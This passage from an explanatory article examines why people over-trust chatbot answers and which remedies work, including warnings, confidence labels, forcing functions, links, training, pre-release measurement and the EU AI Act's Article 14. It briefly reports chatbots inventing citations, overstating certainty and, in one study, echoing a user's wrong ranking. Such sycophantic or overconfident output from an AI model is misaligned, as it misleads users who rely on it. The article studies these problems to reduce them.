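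The evidence on workload is weaker because none of these trials varied the professionals' workload. The registration of the Pakistani trial, published by Veeva, lists fatigue on long shifts among the likely causes of automation bias, but the physicians in the trial had over 12 minutes per case and no waiting patients. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. That could explain errors in a difficult diagnosis, but not a lawyer's failure to look up a citation. A lawyer with a deadline and twenty citations may still skip checking some of them, particularly if the first few turned out to be real.

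Accountability is strong in court. Lawyers sign what they file, opponents have every reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can fine lawyers or refer them for discipline. Yet recorded cases involving American lawyers multiplied after the publicity around *Mata*. The threat of punishment wasn't enough to make every lawyer check, perhaps partly because it seemed remote to those who had never had a citation challenged. But lawyers' use of AI also grew, so there might have been many more cases without the threat.

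In a clinic or a benefits office, a mistake is less likely to be traced to the adviser. A family wrongly told it does not qualify for food assistance may not apply. Nobody then compares the advice with the rules, so neither the caseworker nor the chatbot's developer learns that it was wrong.

Accountability can help only people who are able to check the system. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for every shortfall, and many tried hard to find the cause. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times, but he had no access to the records that might have revealed a fault. He lost a civil case against the Post Office in 2007, and the costs bankrupted him.

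## What reduces over-trust and what does not

Anything that makes people accept fewer of a chatbot's answers will usually make them accept fewer wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a warning leads users to reject one answer in ten at random. Out of 100 answers, they reject one wrong answer and nine right ones on average. A good remedy for over-trust has to lower the number of wrong answers people accept without raising the number of right answers they reject. Many experiments measure only trust, so they can't show whether a remedy does this.

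### Warnings

Most chatbots carry a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had been told about the data sources, but the result was much the same when they were excluded.

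A second study by the same researchers, with 1,059 people, compared the chatbot with a human scientist who gave the same information. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale). The study did not test the disclaimer again, but a disclaimer may have less over-trust to correct in people who already trust a chatbot less than a scientist.

The sunscreen information was also accurate. A good warning shouldn't reduce belief in accurate information, so the first study can't show that disclaimers fail. Testing that requires showing people false answers too. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 Americans rate 18 answers from GPT-3.5, six of them accurate, six with a subtle invention and six with an obvious one. For one question, the subtle invention was that the Sun looks pale violet from space, and the obvious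 one was that it looks neon green. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Type of answer | Accuracy rating (1–5), no warning | Accuracy rating, warning | Inventions detected, no warning | Inventions detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
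| Obvious invention | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more doubtful of false answers without making them doubt true ones. But the improvement was small, since people still missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. The warning also didn't stop them from liking or sharing false answers. Because it appeared beside every answer, it couldn't show which ones were false. It probably worked by making people read more carefully, which helps only if they know enough to recognise a mistake.

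A newer test used harder questions. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans two reasoning problems from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice, a second saw it with a reminder at the end to verify it, a third saw it with doubtful words highlighted, and a fourth saw it without the final answer.

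They measured success with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. The reminder significantly raised the ratio on the reasoning problems, where people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. It did not significantly raise the ratio on the jar task, and neither of the other remedies did so on either task. If the six comparisons were independent and none of the remedies worked, there would be a 26% chance of at least one significant result, so the reminder's success needs to be replicated. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

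The ratio of how often people follow good advice to how often they follow bad advice can make a poor remedy look good. If people go from following 80% of good advice and 40% of bad advice to following 40% and 10%, the ratio rises from 2 to 4. But if good and bad advice are equally common, the right answers they lose outnumber the wrong answers they avoid.

More detailed warnings can lower trust further. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual notice with a set of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply to a health question. Afterwards, the 384 people who read the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for the 116 who saw only the notice. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models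 produce such errors had no clear further effect.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure whether people accepted right or wrong answers, so the lower trust may have been a correction or an overreaction.

### Why a hedge must track the chance of error

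A chatbot can also express doubt about only some of its answers. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user rejects every answer that contains a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and accepts the rest.

| When the chatbot hedges | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 0 |
| On 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 5 | 5 |
| On 20 answers at random | 16 | 16 |
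| On every answer | 0 | 80 |

The chatbots in the second and third rows hedge equally often. In the second row, the user gives up 5 right answers to avoid 15 mistakes, and in the third, 16 right answers to avoid 4. Training a chatbot to hedge more therefore helps only if it hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanations happened to match the model's internal confidence.

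The wording of an answer affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's". All the figures it lists are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

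It also matters whether the chatbot expresses the doubt as its own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement that there was uncertainty was less effective. Perhaps readers take the first-person wording as doubt about that particular answer and the impersonal wording as a remark about the subject.

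The largest test of confidence labels shows how easily they can mislead. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot reply, either right or wrong, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the reply was right.

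On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of replies labelled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong replies were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was right, even though one of the wrong replies multiplied force by mass where it should have divided. The researchers found no sign that labels worked differently on right and wrong replies. If the two effects simply add up, labels that always contradicted the truth would have removed the gap between right and wrong replies, and labels that always matched it would have doubled the gap, but only to about 0.3 points.

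The researchers then revealed whether the reply had been right. Trust fell most when a wrong reply had carried a high-confidence label. So a developer who adds unreliable confidence labels risks more over-trust before users discover a mistake and more distrust afterwards.

### Numbers and highlighted words

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks more exact than a phrase. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could increase over-reliance if someone reads it this way.

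Users may also fail to notice a chatbot's stated reliability. Kellij and Kerstholt told some participants that a chatbot was about 75% reliable, and for some of these participants they also coloured its statements by certainty. Afterwards, only between 48% and 63% of the people in these groups said they had received information about its reliability. Neither the figure nor the colours significantly changed trust. The participants only watched a video of someone else using the chatbot, so they may have paid less attention than a real user would.

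Another approach is to show which parts of an answer are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 Americans eight difficult medical questions and GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. They could open links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with doubtful words highlighted in red.

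| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the chatbot significantly more often overall, apparently whether it was right or wrong. The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but those who saw it clicked links about 43% less often and searched the web about 28% less often than people who saw no scores. They may have taken the diagram as a sign that the answer had already been checked.

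One likely reason for these results is that the researchers deliberately kept the models' usual overconfidence, so wrong answers could carry high confidence scores. Word-by-word scores have a further problem, because they measure the probability the model assigned to each word. In a true sentence, "roughly" may score low because "about" was just as likely, while a false dose may score high. The red highlighting then draws attention to the wrong words, and readers may take its absence elsewhere as a sign that the text is correct.

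In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, by contrast, people working on the reasoning problems followed bad advice significantly less often with highlighting, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often. Those participants had already answered the question themselves, which may have made them more willing to reject advice that looked doubtful.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Designers of AI tools call similar devices cognitive forcing functions. A program might make users give their own answer before seeing its advice, make them wait for the advice, or show it only on request.

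Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested these three designs with 199 people, who chose changes to meals with help from a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often with the forcing designs than when the advice simply appeared with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably needed it less.

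The time these designs take can outweigh their benefit. Suppose answering each question before seeing the chatbot's answer takes a user two minutes and stops them from accepting one in five of its wrong answers. If the chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions, the user spends 200 minutes per 100 questions to avoid one mistake. If it is wrong on 40%, the same 200 minutes prevent eight mistakes, or one every 25 minutes. Each prevented mistake therefore takes more time as chatbots improve. A hospital might accept spending 200 minutes to prevent one mistake in drug doses, but few people would spend that long to avoid a bad restaurant.

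With chatbots the results are less encouraging. All of Bo's participants answered each question before they saw the advice, even in the group with no remedy. They got 36.0% of the reasoning problems right alone and 46.1% with advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's, they would have reached 62.1%, so they gained only 10 of a possible 26 percentage points. The experiment can't show how much answering first helped, because everybody did it, but participants still relied on the advice too much in many cases and too little in others.

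In the more unusual form of forcing, the chatbot gave its reasoning but left the user to work out the final answer. People followed bad advice less often on both tasks, but they took much longer. On the jar task, they also followed good advice less often when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as following it. Some people may not have bothered to do the last calculation.

Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forms of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. They helped least among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Making someone answer first can also make them defend that answer, as the clinical officers in Kenya may have done.

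### Sources and links

A link helps only if someone opens it. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month, Warren and colleagues found that 39 never verified chatbots' answers and 14 always did. The rest checked sometimes, most often by looking for more information online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. These answers are self-reported, and checking sometimes is compatible with the Reuters Institute's finding that only 4% of people who use AI for news regularly click through.

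*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, although people relied less on wrong answers when they noticed that an explanation contradicted itself.

Links that readers don't open may increase over-trust. Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and that trust was lower among people who checked them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people tend to trust answers with references even if the references are invented or irrelevant, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support an answer. The effect may be small, however.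 In Warren's experiment, the source icons were part of a screenshot and could not be opened, and replies with icons did not get reliably higher accuracy ratings than replies without any indicator.

Whether links do more good than harm then depends on how many people open them. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers without links. With links, those who open them accept only 20%, while those who don't are falsely reassured and accept 60%. If a share s of people open the links, they help overall when

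0.2s + 0.6(1 − s) < 0.5, that is, when s > 0.25

With these invented figures, links reduce over-reliance only if at least a quarter of people open them. If only 4% do, people accept about 58% of wrong answers, more than they would without links.

Making answers easier to check should help reduce over-trust. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Several people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to show the exact passage that supported each claim. A reader can compare a claim with a quoted passage in seconds, but checking it against a linked 40-page report may take longer than a new search. Liao and Sundar tested a button that checks an answer for the user, but it affected only people who clicked it.

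Even when checking is easy, people need some understanding of the subject. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty scores said they had used the links for about half of the questions, yet they accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and being very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Half of the chatbot's answers were right, so accepting all of them would have earned the same score.

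### Training

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, what they can do and how to judge their output. It seems an obvious remedy for over-trust, since many people have mistaken ideas about chatbots. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, among people who saw only the usual notice, those who did worse on two test questions about language models trusted the models more. The risk cards reduced this difference.

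Thinking that one understands chatbots may not reduce over-trust. In the sunscreen study, people who rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly found the chatbot slightly more trustworthy, as did those who used chatbots more often. The chatbot's information was accurate, so this isn't evidence of over-trust, but it suggests that a course that mainly makes people feel knowledgeable could increase over-trust.

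Direct tests of training have mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a short lesson about ChatGPT before they solved mathematics puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. The students followed about half of the wrong suggestions. The lesson did not significantly reduce this, but it made them ignore more of the correct suggestions, so it did harm by the standard used here.

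*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Training may also change how people use chatbots without making them use them less, and heavy use is not a problem in itself if the user catches the mistakes. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students' AI literacy predicted how critically they relied on AI but not how heavily.

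Training can improve the questions people ask as well as their judgment of the answers. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied people who ranked items with a chatbot's help. When a user's mistakes carried over into the chatbot's replies, both the advice and the user's final ranking got worse. Lessons in AI literacy and prompt writing made the chatbot less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking directly, but did not stop mistakes from spreading through the conversation.

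A more basic objection is that people can know about a weakness and still give in to it. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026) argues that literacy won't protect users from chatbots because the problem often lies in their desires rather than their knowledge. Its example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was only a program. The article is about harmful attachment to chatbots, where this argument is strongest, because a person who wants comfort from a chatbot may gain nothing by learning how it predicts words.

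The argument can also apply to accuracy, because a tired user may care more about finishing than about being right. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message knew they shouldn't, and the Pakistani physicians did worse when given bad advice even though they had taken an AI course. But neither study included an untrained group for comparison.

Skitka's flight simulator study did have such a group, and it found that a lesson on preventing automation errors helped, while simply telling people to verify did not reliably help. This suggests that training should teach people how to catch particular mistakes with the tools they have. Teaching them how language models work in general may be less useful, and warning them that the models can be wrong adds little if they already know it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment combined with immediate feedback also helped.

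### Measuring over-reliance before release

A company needs users to measure over-reliance on a chatbot, though it can test the chatbot's accuracy without them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that developers should make measuring over-reliance central to research and deployment. They think waiting for widespread harm would be a mistake, particularly because some effects, such as loss of skills, may take years to appear.

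They propose three changes to the usual experiments, in which a person accepts or rejects one piece of advice:

- Researchers should measure how much of an answer people adopt, for example by counting the words or suggestions they keep, because someone may accept a chatbot's argument and reject its conclusion.
- They should look at what happens to the user as well as at the chatbot's output. If a user relies on the chatbot and does not achieve their goal, that counts as over-reliance.
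- They should record other behaviour, such as opening sources and asking follow-up questions, along with users' confidence, learning and well-being.

The second proposal suits questions without a single right answer, such as whether to change careers. But it can count bad luck as over-reliance. Someone who follows excellent career advice from a chatbot and then loses the new job in a recession would count as over-reliant, because they relied on the chatbot and did not get what they wanted. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare many users who had the chatbot with similar users who didn't.

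A study comparing two versions of a chatbot needs about 385 independent judgments of wrong answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers people accept. If the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, people would have to judge nearly 20,000 ordinary answers per version to see that many errors. Researchers therefore plant errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and people may become suspicious if they meet too many.

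Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend changes to the chatbots. Developers could stop rewarding unwarranted certainty during training, add an extra click before important decisions, and remove typing indicators that make a program seem human. They could also publish plain summaries of how well a model does at different tasks, since few users know what a score of 85% on an exam benchmark means for them. These summaries would show weak areas that a single accuracy figure hides, but they would help only people who read them.

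One objection is that over-reliance will matter less as AI improves. The paper argues that errors become harder to detect as systems become more capable and convincing. These claims can both be true, because a chatbot that makes a tenth as many mistakes does less total harm even if users accept all of them, unless users also start to trust it with much more serious decisions. That is a reason to measure both how many errors people accept and how much harm those errors do, since neither figure alone shows whether an improved chatbot is safer.

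### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

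The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, policing, border control and helping judges research the law.

Most everyday use of chatbots falls outside both groups. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk because someone asks it about a drug dose. A research tool for judges would normally be on the list, but one that a lawyer uses to write a brief generally would not. Article 14 would therefore have done little about most of the invented citations in Charlotin's database. A benefits agency's system for deciding claims is also on the list, but a chatbot that helps a charity's caseworkers advise clients probably isn't.

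The requirement has also not yet taken effect. It was due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 is strongest where it gives overseers the power to act, because knowing about automation bias doesn't help an employee who isn't allowed to overrule the system. But it sets no limit on how many wrong outputs overseers may accept. A provider could explain automation bias in a manual without showing that anyone made fewer mistakes after reading it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators can't enforce rules on over-reliance effectively without precise ways to measure it. A provider could measure overseers' mistakes by testing them with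 planted errors and reporting how many wrong outputs they accepted and how many right ones they rejected.
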